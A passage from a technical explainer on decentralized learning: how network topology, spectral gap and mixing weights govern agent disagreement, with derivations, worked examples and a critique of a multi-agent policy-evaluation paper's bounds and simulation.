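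*Network Topology and Communication-Computation Tradeoffs in Decentralized Optimization* (Nedić, Olshevsky and Rabbat, 2017) surveys these scaling laws and shows that, with a cautious form of the Metropolis weights, no connected network with two-way links needs more than order K² rounds of averaging. If every pair of agents is linked at random with a probability slightly above (ln K)/K, the gap almost certainly stays above a fixed value as K grows. Wireless sensors scattered over a square, each linked only to those within radio range, do much worse, with an averaging time that grows at most like K ln K.

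Published figures for the star disagree. Nedić and colleagues bound its averaging time by order K², and *Exponential Graph is Provably Efficient for Decentralized Deep Training* (Ying, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) lists its gap as order 1/K². In *Distributed Detection*, the bound on the penalty for decentralised learning on a star grows only with the logarithm of K, as if the gap were constant. With Metropolis weights the gap is exactly 1/K, so the K² bound on the time is correct but loose.

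On a star with symmetric, doubly stochastic weights, the spectral gap shrinks towards zero as the number of agents K grows. The weights that all agents give the hub's number sum to one, so the other K − 1 agents can give it at most 1/(K − 1) each on average. In a large star, they therefore keep nearly all of their own numbers and agree slowly. If each agent instead takes the plain average over itself and its neighbours, λ is 1/2 for a star of any size. But with 16 agents, the hub's starting number then counts for 35% of the final value instead of 6%.

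### Bottlenecks

For symmetric W there is a formula that shows which links hold a network back. Take any pattern v whose entries add up to zero. Then

1 − λ ≤ Σ wₖₗ (vₖ − vₗ)² / Σ vₖ²,

where the sum on top runs over the links and the sum below over the agents. To show that a gap is small, it is enough to find one pattern for which the right side is small, which happens when agents with strong links between them hold similar numbers.

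In the two joined groups of eight, let every agent in one group hold 1 and every agent in the other hold −1. Of the 57 links, 56 join agents with equal numbers and contribute nothing. The remaining link has weight 1/9 and joins numbers that differ by 2, so the right side is (1/9) × 4/16, or about 0.028. The true gap is 0.023. Adding links within the groups can't help much, because information still passes between them through a single link.

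If every link has the same weight α, the right side is α times a quantity that depends only on the graph. The smallest value of that quantity over all patterns is the graph's algebraic connectivity, which Miroslav Fiedler introduced in 1973. It is zero exactly when the graph is disconnected. The gap equals α times the algebraic connectivity unless the slowest-decaying pattern has a negative eigenvalue. For 16 agents, the algebraic connectivity is 16 for the complete graph, 1 for the star and 0.15 for the ring. The star's gap is still only slightly larger than the ring's, because its links can carry a weight of only 1/16, compared with 1/3 on the ring.

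The Cheeger bound turns the idea of a bottleneck into limits on both sides. Take a group containing at most half of the agents, add up the weights on the links that leave it, and divide by the number of agents in the group. Let Φ be the smallest value that any such group gives. If μ is the largest eigenvalue of W after the 1 that belongs to agreement, then

Φ²/2 ≤ 1 − μ ≤ 2Φ.

Both sides of the bound matter in practice:

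- In the two joined groups, Φ is (1/9)/8, or 1/72. The bound puts the gap between 0.0001 and 0.028, and the true value is near the top.
- Cutting the 16-agent ring in half severs two links of weight 1/3, so Φ is (2/3)/8, or 1/12. The bound puts the gap between 0.0035 and 0.167, and the true value is 0.051. On larger rings the gap falls further and further below the upper limit, because 2Φ shrinks like 1/K, while the gap and the lower limit both shrink like 1/K².

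A small Φ always means a small gap, but a long network can also be slow even if it has no single narrow point. The bound does not cover negative eigenvalues, which need a separate check.

### The limit for sparse networks

Suppose every agent has d links, and gives weight 1/(d + 1) to itself and to each neighbour. If d stays fixed while the network grows, the gap cannot stay arbitrarily close to 1. The Alon–Boppana bound, named after Noga Alon and Ravi Boppana, implies that λ is at least

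(1 + 2√(d − 1)) / (d + 1),

minus a term that vanishes as K grows. For large networks, the gap is therefore at most about 0.04 with three links per agent, 0.11 with four, 0.30 with eight and 0.49 with sixteen. With two links the limit is zero, as the ring shows. Small networks can do better: the hypercube of 16 agents has four links per agent and a gap of 0.4.

Ramanujan graphs meet this limit, and Joel Friedman proved that a random network in which every agent has d links almost certainly comes very close to it. Randomly rewiring a torus of 1,024 agents would therefore raise the gap from 0.008 to about 0.11 without adding a link.

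Chow, Shi and colleagues looked for the network that needs the least total communication to reach a given accuracy, and found that expanders are near-optimal (*Expander Graph and Communication-Efficient Decentralized Optimization*, 2016). This result helps only designers who can choose the links. Ying and colleagues point out that machines in a data centre can form any network, whereas the links between wireless devices depend on where the devices are.

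### Choosing the weights

Even when the links are fixed, the weights can change. If every link has weight α, each eigenvalue of W is 1 minus α times an eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, the matrix with each agent's number of links on the diagonal and −1 for each link. The Laplacian's smallest eigenvalue is 0. The next one, a, is the algebraic connectivity, and the largest is b. Raising α makes the disagreement pattern for a shrink faster, but eventually pushes the eigenvalue 1 − αb towards −1, which makes the pattern for b shrink more slowly. Xiao and Boyd show that the best shared weight is α = 2/(a + b), which makes both patterns shrink at the same rate.

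On the 16-agent ring, this gives each link a weight of 0.482 and each agent's own number a weight of 0.037. λ falls from 0.949 to 0.927, so reducing disagreement a hundredfold takes about 60 rounds instead of 88. On the star, each link gets a weight of 2/17, the hub gives its own number a weight of −13/17, and λ falls from 0.9375 to 0.882. No other symmetric weights give a smaller λ on either network, because all the links in a ring or a star play the same role.

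In irregular networks, links need different weights. For the two joined groups, raising the weight of the connecting link from 1/9 to 0.44 and lowering the weights between its two end agents and the rest of their groups to 0.08 more than doubles the gap, to 0.048. Xiao and Boyd mention that in this kind of network, optimal weights can outperform a single cautious weight on every link by a factor that grows without limit as the network grows.

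On a random network of 50 agents and 200 links, the rule 1/max(dₖ, dₗ) gave λ = 0.949 and the best single weight for all links gave 0.947, both well above the optimum of 0.902. A search for weights that keep λ at 0.910 while using few links found a solution that needs only 96 of the 200. On a network of 10,000 agents and 100,000 links, 400 steps of a simple search lowered λ from 0.730 to 0.473.

Finding the optimum normally requires a map of the network. For a scheme in which agents average in random pairs, Boyd, Ghosh and colleagues (2006), in *Randomized Gossip Algorithms*, devised a search that agents can run using only messages to their neighbours. Nedić and colleagues describe another way to speed up agreement, in which agents remember their previous averages and move a little further in the direction of the latest change. If the agents know a reasonable upper limit on K, agreement takes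 order K rounds on any connected network, instead of order K².

The weights that average fastest aren't always best for learners, because learning adds new disagreement every round. Xiao, Boyd and Kim, in *Distributed Average Consensus with Least-Mean-Square Deviation*, instead choose weights that minimise the long-run disagreement when random noise disturbs every update. A pattern of disagreement with eigenvalue μ then settles at a variance proportional to 1/(1 − μ²), so the total depends on the eigenvalues of all these patterns, not only the largest in magnitude.

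### Networks that change from round to round

If the weights change, each round has its own matrix, W₁, W₂ and so on, and the disagreement left after t rounds depends on the product Wₜ⋯W₂W₁. This product can have a large spectral gap even if every matrix in it has a gap of zero.

The four agents on a ring again hold 8, 0, 4 and 0, but this time they average in pairs, each giving weight 1/2 to itself and 1/2 to its partner.

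| Round | Pairs | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 with 2, 3 with 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 with 3, 4 with 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Two rounds give the exact mean for any starting numbers because W₂W₁ = J, even though neither matrix has a spectral gap. The two pairs in round 1 don't exchange anything with each other, so the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) survives that round unchanged, but round 2 removes it. Round 1 removes the pattern (1, −1, −1, 1), which would survive round 2. The two rounds take eight messages in total, the same number that the ring with weights of 1/3 uses in one round to cut disagreement to a third.

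General guarantees for changing networks are much weaker. If σ is below 1 in every round, each round multiplies disagreement by at most the largest σ. In the pairwise schedule, σ is 1 in both rounds, so this bound doesn't guarantee any decrease. Nedić and colleagues also prove that agents reach agreement if the links that appear within every window of B rounds together connect the network, every agent keeps part of its own number, and the positive weights never drop below some fixed value. For the pairwise schedule, their proof guarantees only that the spread between the largest and smallest numbers falls by 0.8% every eight rounds. They note that bounds from this proof tend to scale poorly with K.

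### Random pairs and lost messages

When chance decides who averages with whom, the spectral gap of the average matrix E[W] can be badly misleading. Suppose two agents toss a coin each round and swap their numbers if it lands heads. Every entry of E[W] is 1/2, so E[W] equals J and has the largest possible gap, but the agents' numbers never get any closer.

Boyd and colleagues show that the expected squared distance from the mean after a round is at most its previous value times the second-largest eigenvalue of E[WᵀW]. For the coin-tossing agents, WᵀW is always the identity matrix, so that eigenvalue is 1 and the bound correctly does not guarantee any decrease.

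In this scheme, one agent at a time wakes up at random and averages equally with a random neighbour. Averaging the same pair a second time changes nothing, so WᵀW = W, and here the second-largest eigenvalue of the average matrix does bound the fraction of the squared distance that remains, on average, after each meeting. On the four-agent ring this eigenvalue is 3/4. Four meetings use eight messages and leave at most 32% of the squared distance on average, whereas one round of the ring with weights of 1/3 leaves 11% and the pairwise schedule leaves none. The main advantage of random meetings is that they need no coordination.

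The same calculation covers lost messages. Suppose each link of the ring with weights of 1/3 fails half the time, independently of the others, and the two agents it connects each move its weight to their own numbers. The expected squared distance then shrinks to at most 5/9 of its value each round, instead of 1/9. If a message is lost in only one direction, the columns of W may no longer sum to one, and the network mean shifts.

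### Exponential graphs and exact averaging

Exponential graphs extend the pairwise idea to larger networks. The agents are numbered from 0 to K − 1 around a circle. In the static version, each agent averages with the agents 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places away, using equal weights. Ying and colleagues prove that the gap is 2/(1 + ⌈log₂ K⌉) for even K, where the brackets mean rounding up, and slightly larger for odd K. Earlier papers wrongly took the gap to be constant. For 16 agents λ is 0.6, the same as for the hypercube, but the exponential graph also works when K is not a power of two.

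In the one-peer version, each agent uses just one of these links per round, in turn, with weights of 1/2. After averaging with the agent one place away, every agent holds the mean of two neighbouring numbers. The next round, with the agent two places away, gives it the mean of four in a row, and the count keeps doubling each round. If K is a power of two, log₂ K rounds give the exact mean. Sixteen agents need four rounds and 64 messages in total. The static version sends 64 messages in a single round and may still leave 60% of the disagreement.

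The agents can use the links in any order, as long as they use each one once. If they choose links at random with repeats, they may miss one, and then the averaging is not exact. The averaging is also not exact when K is not a power of two. For example, with three agents and two rounds, exact averaging would require each agent to give its partner a weight α with α(1 − α) = 1/3, but α(1 − α) is at most 1/4 for real α.

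*Communication-Efficient Topologies for Decentralized Learning with O(1) Consensus Rate* (2022) presents networks whose mixing rate does not worsen as they grow. In *Beyond Exponential Graph* (2023), Takezawa, Sato and colleagues found schedules that let any number of agents K reach the exact mean, even if each agent has only one partner per round. The number of rounds grows in proportion to log K.

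Their method for five agents shows how. Suppose agents 1 to 4 hold 8, 0, 4 and 0, and agent 5 holds 13, so the mean is 5. In two rounds of pairing, agents 1 to 4 all reach 3. Agents 4 and 5 then average, each giving the other's number a weight of 4/5. Agent 5 gets (4/5) × 3 + (1/5) × 13 = 5, the mean of all five, while agent 4 gets 11. The first four agents now hold 3, 3, 3 and 11, whose mean is also 5, so two more rounds of pairing bring them all to 5.

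*Beyond Exponential Graph* also includes links that exact averaging doesn't require, such as one between two agents who already agree. The extra links help keep the agents' numbers close when learning between rounds moves them apart again. The agents never reach exact agreement while they keep learning, but repeating the schedule limits how long each disagreement lasts. With a one-peer exponential graph on 16 agents, any difference that a learning step introduces is gone four rounds later. *Scaling Up Data Parallelism in Decentralized Deep Learning* (2025) notes that production systems have made little use of such graphs despite these advantages.

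## How is the bound on disagreement derived?

With fixed weights, the bound on long-run disagreement comes from adding up what averaging leaves of every past learning step.

### From the update to the bound

Let x(t) be a table with one row per agent, containing that agent's parameters at the start of round t, and let g(t) be the table of the agents' update directions. The two-step update is

x(t+1) = W(x(t) + αg(t)).

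The table Jx(t) has the centroid in every row, so D(t) = x(t) − Jx(t) contains each agent's difference from the centroid. Averaging does not move the centroid (JW = J), so Jx(t+1) = J(x(t) + αg(t)). Subtracting this from the update gives

D(t+1) = (W − J)(x(t) + αg(t)).

The matrix W − J turns any table with identical rows into zeros, because (W − J)J = J − J = 0. It therefore makes no difference whether x(t) on the right includes the centroid, or whether g(t) includes the mean update. Leaving both out gives

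D(t+1) = (W − J)(D(t) + αs(t)),

where s(t) = g(t) − Jg(t) contains the differences between the agents' updates and the mean update. If every agent moves by the same amount in the same direction, however far, the agents get no further apart.

For symmetric W, multiplying by W − J leaves at most a fraction λ of the root-mean-square size of the rows. Let d(t) be the agents' root-mean-square distance from the centroid, and let G be a number that the root-mean-square size of the rows of s(t) never exceeds. Then

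d(t+1) ≤ λ(d(t) + αG).

Applying this inequality t times gives

d(t) ≤ λᵗd(0) + αG(λ + λ² + … + λᵗ).

The first term is what remains of the initial disagreement, and it fades away. In the second, αGλʲ is the most that can remain of a learning step after j rounds of averaging. The geometric series in the bracket never exceeds λ/(1 − λ), so in the long run

disagreement ≤ αGλ/(1 − λ).

The same steps work for noisy updates if G bounds the root mean square over both the randomness and the agents. If W is not symmetric, σ replaces λ, provided σ is below 1.

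For 16 agents with α = 0.01 and G = 1, the bound is 0.187 on the ring with weights of 1/3 and 0.015 on the hypercube. The agents on the ring would need a step size about one twelfth as large to match the hypercube's bound. If the agents start in agreement, the bound reaches 99% of its final value after about 88 rounds on the ring and 9 on the hypercube. Disagreement reaches that final value only if the agents' updates keep differing in the worst possible way.

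*Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) derives a recursion of the same form for weights that give agents unequal influence. It subtracts an average weighted by each agent's influence and replaces J with a matrix in which every row lists those influences.

### What G has to cover

The derivation only requires a bound on how much the agents' updates differ, but many analyses bound the size of the whole gradient. In *Distributed Learning in Non-Convex Environments*, Vlaski and Sayed (2019) assume only that any two agents' gradients at the same point differ by at most a fixed amount. For example, suppose each agent's cost is half the squared distance between its parameters and a private target. Each agent's gradient grows without limit as its parameters move away from its target, but two agents' gradients at the same point always differ by the distance between their targets.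 If all agents have the same cost function, their updates at the same point differ only because of sampling noise.

The bound also depends slightly on the order of the two steps. If agents average their old parameters and then add their updates, the inequality becomes d(t+1) ≤ λd(t) + αG, and the long-run bound is αG/(1 − λ). This is larger than the other bound by αG, the contribution of the latest learning step, which the agents have not yet averaged. For the 16 agents above, the bounds become 0.197 on the ring and 0.025 on the hypercube.

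In *On the Convergence of Decentralized Gradient Descent*, Yuan, Ling and Yin (2013) prove a bound of this second form on each agent's distance from the centroid. In place of G, they use a limit on the combined size of all K agents' gradients. Most earlier proofs assumed that gradients stay bounded, but Yuan, Ling and Yin derive the limit from the agents' initial costs, assuming that every cost is convex (its curve never bends downwards) and that the step size is small enough.

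If the step size shrinks over time, disagreement shrinks with it. Choi and Kim (2022), in *On the convergence of decentralized gradient descent with diminishing stepsize, revisited*, show this by splitting the sum over past updates into two halves. The agents have averaged the updates from the first half at least about t/2 times, so at most a fraction of about λ^(t/2) of the disagreement those updates caused remains. The updates from the second half used step sizes no larger than the one at time t/2, so they add at most a constant times that step size, divided by 1 − λ.

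### When the updates depend on the agents' own parameters

So far G has been a fixed number. But each agent computes its update at its own parameters, so agents whose parameters are far apart may update differently for that reason alone, which can push their parameters further apart.

Suppose that moving an agent's parameters by a distance r changes its update by at most Lr. Let G₀ be the largest root-mean-square difference between the updates if all agents computed them at the centroid. The actual differences are then at most G₀ + Ld(t), and

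d(t+1) ≤ λ((1 + αL)d(t) + αG₀).

This guarantees that disagreement stays bounded only if λ(1 + αL) is below 1, which means

α < (1 − λ)/(λL).

Under that condition, long-run disagreement is at most αG₀λ/(1 − λ − αλL). The table shows this bound for networks of 16 agents with α = 0.01.

| Network | Bound with G = 1 | Largest α if L = 1 | Bound if L = 1 and G₀ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypercube | 0.015 | 0.667 | 0.015 |
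| Star | 0.150 | 0.067 | 0.176 |
| Ring | 0.187 | 0.053 | 0.230 |
| Path | 0.771 | 0.013 | 3.36 |

On the path, a step size of 0.01 is close to the largest allowed value, and the bound is more than four times the one with a fixed G. *High-Probability Convergence Guarantees of Decentralized SGD* (2025) gives a step-size limit of the same form for learning from noisy gradients, (1 − λ)/(λLB√48), where B comes from its assumptions about how the agents' gradients grow. In that paper, the step size must also shrink with the square root of the planned number of rounds, so in long enough runs the network no longer determines the largest allowed step.

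The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. Yuan, Ling and Yin consider agents with convex costs who average their old parameters and add a gradient computed at those old parameters. They prove convergence for any α up to (1 + μ)/L, where μ is the smallest eigenvalue of W. If no eigenvalue is negative, a step size of 1/L guarantees convergence on any connected network, however small its spectral gap.

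Negative eigenvalues can make that version of the update diverge. In Yuan, Ling and Yin's example, three agents share the same cost, (L/2)(x − 1)², and one eigenvalue of W is 3τ − 1, where τ is a weight between 0 and 1/3. Starting from 1, 0 and 2, the agents converge if α is below 3τ/L and diverge if it is above. With τ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.3/L, whereas an agent learning alone could use any step size up to 2/L. *Diffusion Adaptation over Networks* (2012) shows that agents fitting linear models to noisy data avoid this problem if they learn first and then average, or average first and then learn from the averaged parameters. Both orders are stable on average with any weights, as long as each agent would be stable alone.

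If an agent would be unstable alone, the spectral gap does limit the step size α. Choi and Kim give an example with two agents whose costs are 10x² and −6x². The average cost, 2x², has its minimum at 0, but the second agent's own cost keeps falling as it moves away from 0, so only averaging can keep it from diverging. Suppose each agent gives the other's parameter a weight of 0.2, so that λ = 0.6. If the agents average their old parameters and add a gradient step computed at those same parameters, then by Choi and Kim's formula they diverge once α exceeds 1/150. The same calculation for the learn-then-average order gives a threshold of 1/90. A central learner would be stable for step sizes up to 1/2.

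In this example, the learn-then-average threshold is proportional to (1 − λ)/λ for any weights, as in the general condition. But it is only a third of (1 − λ)/(λL), which is 1/30 here, because G₀ is not fixed either. The two agents' gradients are 20x and −12x, so they differ more the further the centroid is from 0. Disagreement then pushes the centroid further from 0, which in turn increases the disagreement. Choi and Kim's own guarantee tracks both the disagreement and the centroid's distance from 0, and for these numbers it allows step sizes up to about 0.0029.

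The dependence on parameters can also lower the bound. If each agent's cost is half its squared distance from a private target, every learning step multiplies the differences between agents by 1 − α, then adds the differences due to their targets. The bound becomes αGλ/(1 − λ(1 − α)), which on the path of 16 agents is 0.435 instead of 0.771.

### Evaluating a policy through noisy observations

In a study published in the *IEEE Open Journal of Control Systems*, Kayaalp and colleagues use the same kind of pull to bound disagreement in a harder problem, where agents see the state of the world only through noise. The agents keep their policies fixed and learn the team value of those policies.

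A central computer with every agent's observations and actions could work out the correct belief about the state with Bayes' rule. For agents that exchange messages only with their neighbours, computing this belief exactly is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method does it efficiently for large problems. The agents therefore approximate it while they learn. Each round has six steps:

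1. Each agent makes a noisy observation and updates its belief with Bayes' rule, raising the observation's likelihood to the power β.
2. It averages its belief geometrically with its neighbours' beliefs.
3. It acts on its own belief and receives its private reward.
4. It predicts the next state. It knows its neighbours' actions, and for all other agents it averages over the actions that their policies might choose.
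5. It computes a TD error from its own reward, belief and prediction, and updates its value parameters.
6. It averages its value parameters arithmetically with its neighbours'.

The value estimate for a belief b is φ(b)ᵀx, where φ turns the belief into a list of features and x contains their weights. If agent k has belief bₖ and predicts belief pₖ for the next round, its TD error is δₖ = rₖ + γφ(pₖ)ᵀxₖ − φ(bₖ)ᵀxₖ, and its learning step is

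zₖ = (1 − 2ρα)xₖ + αδₖφ(bₖ).

The factor 1 − 2ρα is regularisation, which pulls the parameters slightly towards zero at every step.

Each message contains one probability per state, or one number per value parameter, so its length does not depend on the size of the team. The agents never send raw observations or rewards. But each agent needs an accurate model of how its own observations depend on the state and how the state changes.

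### What the proof assumes

- W is symmetric and doubly stochastic, the network is connected, and at least one agent keeps part of its own number.
- Rewards lie between 0 and R.
- The list of features has length at most F, and changing a belief by a distance r changes the features by at most Mr.
- The logarithm of the probability of any possible observation is at most B in absolute value.
- Whatever the agents do, the state's past matters less and less. For any two current states, the distributions of the next state differ by at most κ < 1, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities.
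- If an agent also knew the actions of agents one link further away, the logarithm of its predicted probability for any next state would change by at most τ.
- The regularisation is strong enough: ρ > γFM/√2.

The main result on disagreement, Theorem 2, takes ρ to be at least 0.75γFM. After enough rounds, the agents' mean distance from the centroid is at most

αλε/(1 − λ), plus a term of order α²,

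where ε = RF(1 + 2Δ(1 + γ)/(0.08γ)) and Δ limits the average distance between an agent's belief and the belief of a central computer.

### How the proof works

The learning step is linear in the agent's parameters. Substituting the TD error gives

zₖ = ((1 − 2ρα)I − αHₖ)xₖ + αrₖφ(bₖ), where Hₖ = φ(bₖ)(φ(bₖ) − γφ(pₖ))ᵀ.

Each agent has its own matrix Hₖ because each has its own belief. Kayaalp and colleagues write it as H + Eₖ, where H is the matrix that a central computer would get from all the observations, and Eₖ is the error due to agent k's belief. Since H is the same for everyone, it moves all agents at the centroid in the same way, and W − J removes this shared part. If A = (1 − 2ρα)I − αH, the remaining differences follow

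D(t+1) = (W − J)[A·D(t) + α(reward terms − belief errors)],

where A acts on each agent's row separately. In the bracket, agent k's reward term is rₖφ(bₖ), and its belief error is Eₖxₖ.

The proof then limits how much A can stretch a difference between agents. H has one part that can only shrink differences and another that can stretch them by at most √2γFM, because two beliefs are never more than √2 apart. Regularisation shrinks differences by 2ρ, which is at least 1.5γFM. The shrinking therefore exceeds the stretching by at least c = 0.08γFM, so each learning step multiplies differences by at most 1 − αc.

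The same contraction keeps the parameters themselves bounded. Each round shrinks them by a factor of 1 − αc and adds at most αRF per agent, so their root-mean-square size levels off at no more than RF/c, or R/(0.08γM). Multiplying this by the average size of Eₖ limits the belief errors, and adding the largest possible reward term, RF, gives ε. The root-mean-square distance from the centroid then obeys, on average,

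d(t+1) ≤ λ(1 − αc)d(t) + αλε,

which is the general inequality with ε in place of G and a slightly smaller factor in front of d(t). Summing the series gives a long-run bound of αλε/(1 − λ(1 − αc)).

This bound is looser than necessary because it counts the full size of the reward terms, although only the differences between agents remain after multiplication by W − J. If all agents had the same rewards and beliefs, they would end up in complete agreement, but ε would still be at least RF. The proof also makes a small mistake by treating a limit on each agent's average belief error as a limit on the largest error in the team. Correcting this would make ε larger but leave the factor λ/(1 − λ) unchanged.

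### What happens when the gap is very small

To get the simpler formula in Theorem 2, Kayaalp and colleagues drop the contraction and replace 1 − λ(1 − αc) with 1 − λ. This hardly matters on a well-connected network, but it matters a lot once the gap is about as small as αc. For example, let γ = 0.9, F = M = 1 and α = 0.1, so that αc = 0.0072:

| λ | αλ/(1 − λ) | αλ/(1 − λ(1 − αc)) |
|---|---|---|
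| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 5.8 |
| 0.999 | 99.9 | 12.2 |
| approaching 1 | no limit | 13.9 |

Both columns are in multiples of ε. The simplified bound diverges as λ approaches 1, but the bound from the proof levels off at ε/c. Even agents that never communicate stay within a fixed distance of one another, because regularisation pulls them all towards zero. The limit on the parameters' size bounds disagreement at least as strictly, since the root-mean-square distance from the centroid cannot exceed the root-mean-square size of the parameters. With R = 1, this limit caps disagreement at 13.9 for any ε.

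The step size α does not affect these ceilings. On a network with a reasonably large spectral gap, halving α roughly halves the bound. When the gap is far smaller than αc, halving α changes the bound very little, because old differences between the agents also decay half as fast.

### Errors in the beliefs

The network also affects ε, through the belief error Δ. Theorem 1 limits the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the central belief and an agent's belief. In the long run it is at most

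(2√K βmB + (K − n)τ)/(1 − κ),

where m is the larger of λ and |1 − K/β|, and n is the size of the smallest neighbourhood in the network, counting the agent itself.

The first term comes from the observations, because agent k gives agent l's new evidence weight βwₖₗ instead of 1. It disappears if β = K and all weights are 1/K. The second term comes from actions that an agent doesn't see. Each further link of distance can add an error of up to τ, and the worst network has K − n such links. Kayaalp and colleagues note that this count grows only like ln K/ln N if every agent has N > 1 neighbours.

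Old belief errors shrink by a factor of κ per round because the state keeps changing. Summing them gives another geometric series, with ratio κ instead of λ. Since λ affects just the size of each new error, the limit grows only in proportion to λ and does not contain 1/(1 − λ).

Setting β = K/(1 + λ) gives a smaller limit on the divergence than the natural choice, β = K. With 8 agents and λ = 0.6, βm is 3 for β = 5 and 4.8 for β = 8.

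### Comparison with central training

To judge how good the centroid's estimate is, Kayaalp and colleagues compare it with a baseline in which agents still act on their own beliefs, but a central computer collects all their observations and actions, averages the rewards and learns a single set of value parameters. The agents keep their own beliefs in the baseline because in a fully central system they would act on better beliefs, and so follow a different policy with a different value.

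Theorem 3 limits the distance between the centroid and the baseline's parameters to

ΔRε′/c, where ε′ = 2F(1 + γ)/(0.08γ) + M.

The step size α does not appear in this formula. W − J does not affect the centroid, so only the contraction in the learning step brings the centroid and the baseline together, removing a fraction αc of their distance per round. Belief errors add a distance proportional to α per round, so α cancels when the two balance. Smaller steps reduce disagreement between agents because averaging removes a share of it each round that doesn't depend on α. But smaller steps can't correct belief errors, which lead the team to different parameters from the central computer's.

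The limit falls to zero when Δ does, but otherwise it is very loose. With γ = 0.9 and R = F = M = 1, it is about 747Δ. The team's and the baseline's parameters each have size at most 13.9, so they are never more than 27.8 apart. Theorem 3 therefore improves on this only if Δ is below about 0.04.

### The simulation

Kayaalp and colleagues tested the method on eight sensors tracking a moving target, such as a spy drone, on a 10×10 grid. The sensors' positions are random but fixed, and their observations get noisier as the target gets further away. Each sensor aims a jamming beam at the cell it estimates is most likely to contain the target. It receives a reward of 1 for a hit and 0.2 for missing by fewer than three cells. The target tends to move to nearby cells that are far from the average position of the beams. Sensors that are close together give each other larger weights, and those too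 far apart do not communicate.

The simulation used α = 0.1, ρ = 0.0001 and β = 8, and the results are averages over three runs. The sensors' mean squared distance from the centroid fell quickly and settled at a small value. Their average squared TD error ended up close to the baseline's. The fully central system had a higher error, which Kayaalp and colleagues attribute to the different policy it evaluates.

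The sensors' agreement does not confirm Theorem 2, because the regularisation was far too weak for the theorem to apply. The features were the beliefs themselves, so F and M are both 1 and the condition is ρ > 0.707γ. The experiment used a ρ of 0.0001, which meets the condition only if γ is below 0.00014, and that would give future rewards almost no weight. Kayaalp and colleagues don't report γ, but at 0.9 the condition requires a ρ above 0.636, more than 6,000 times the value they used. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the proof allows each learning step to increase the size of the parameters by up to 13%, so the proof no longer limits how large they can become.

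Regularisation strong enough for the theorem would badly distort the learned values. Suppose the state never changes, every agent knows it, and each round gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9 the true value is 10. A regularised learner settles at 1/(2ρ + 1 − γ), which is 9.98 for ρ = 0.0001 but only 0.69 for ρ = 0.675, the smallest ρ that Theorem 2's formula allows. Kayaalp and colleagues list the need for regularisation as a limitation and leave open whether one can prove similar bounds without it.

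Theorem 1 does not depend on ρ, but it is not informative here either. The observations range over 100 cells, so some cell has a probability of at most 1/100, and B is at least ln 100, or about 4.6. With K = β = 8, the bound on belief error exceeds √2, the largest possible distance between two beliefs, unless λ is below about 0.003.

All the runs used the same communication network, so they also don't test how disagreement depends on λ. Testing that would require running the same sensors and target on several networks with different spectral gaps.

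## When is the bound tight, and what lowers disagreement?

The bound αGλ/(1 − λ) describes the worst case, in which the agents' updates differ in every round by the full amount G, in the pattern that averaging shrinks most slowly, and always in the same direction. An example with two agents is enough to show how strongly disagreement depends on the direction staying the same.

### Steady pushes and random noise

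Suppose each of two agents gives the other's number a weight w below 1/2 and keeps the rest for its own. Averaging then multiplies the difference between them by λ = 1 − 2w. Agent 1's data push its parameter up by αg in every round, and agent 2's data push its parameter down by the same amount. The centroid stays where it is, and each agent's distance from it follows

d(t+1) = λ(d(t) + αg).

The disagreement settles at exactly αgλ/(1 − λ), which is the general bound with G = g, so no smaller bound can hold for every set of updates of size G.

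If the push is random instead of steady, each round uses a new random number with mean zero and root-mean-square size σ to push agent 1 up and agent 2 down. (This σ is not the singular value of W.) Pushes from different rounds are independent, so their mean squares add rather than their sizes. The mean squared distance follows d² → λ²(d² + α²σ²), and the root-mean-square distance settles at αλσ/√(1 − λ²).

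| λ | Steady push, in units of αg | Random push, in units of ασ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.1 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 7.0 |

Shrinking the gap from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the effect of a steady push by 11 but the effect of noise by only 3.4. The bound describes persistent differences well but greatly overstates the effect of noise. If the two agents' noises are independent of each other, part of the noise moves both agents together, and the disagreement from noise falls to 1.5 at a gap of 0.1 and 5.0 at a gap of 0.01.

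Agents with different private rewards usually have persistent differences, while agents that draw data from the same source differ only by noise. But Takezawa, Koloskova and Stich (2026) point out in *Improved Convergence Analysis of Topology Dependence in Decentralized SGD* that if one model fits every agent's data perfectly, the persistent differences can vanish at the optimum even though the data differ.

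A real push weakens as an agent moves towards the parameters its own data favour, as in the earlier example with private targets. *Tight Analysis of Decentralized SGD* (Versini, Mangold and Dieuleveut, 2026) shows how to allow for this when the costs are smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount) and the gradients are noise-free. The formula for steady pushes is then exact, provided g is the push at the point where the agents come to rest.

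For example, suppose each agent's cost is half its squared distance from a private target, the targets are 1 and −1, α = 0.01 and λ = 0.99. The agents settle about 0.50 from the centroid, where the push is about 0.50, compared with 1 at the centroid. Since λ/(1 − λ) = 99, the formula gives 0.01 × 0.50 × 99 ≈ 0.50, which matches that distance. Using the push at the centroid would give 0.99.

### Every eigenvalue counts

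With more than two agents, each pattern of disagreement settles at its own level. In a pattern with eigenvalue μ, disagreement from a steady push settles at αμ/(1 − μ) times the size of the push, and disagreement from noise settles at α|μ|/√(1 − μ²) times the size of the noise.

| Eigenvalue | Steady push | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 | 7.0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.9 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
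| −0.99 | 0.50 | 7.0 |

Eigenvalues near 1 amplify steady pushes, but those near −1 do not. When μ is near −1, each round of averaging reverses the difference between the agents, so the next push in the same direction cancels most of the last one. The effect is never more than half of a single push. Noise has no fixed direction, so the reversal does not reduce its effect.

The effect of persistent differences therefore depends on their position in the network. On the 16-agent ring with weights of 1/3, suppose the data push the parameters of half the agents up by αg and those of the other half down by αg. If the two kinds alternate around the ring, disagreement settles at 0.25αg. If each kind occupies one half of the ring, it settles at 17.0αg, close to the bound of 18.7αg. A designer who knows which agents have similar data can lower disagreement by linking agents whose data differ.

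Independent noise has no preferred pattern and puts the same variance into each one. For small steps, the mean squared disagreement is then α²σ² times the average

(1/K) Σ μᵢ²/(1 − μᵢ²),

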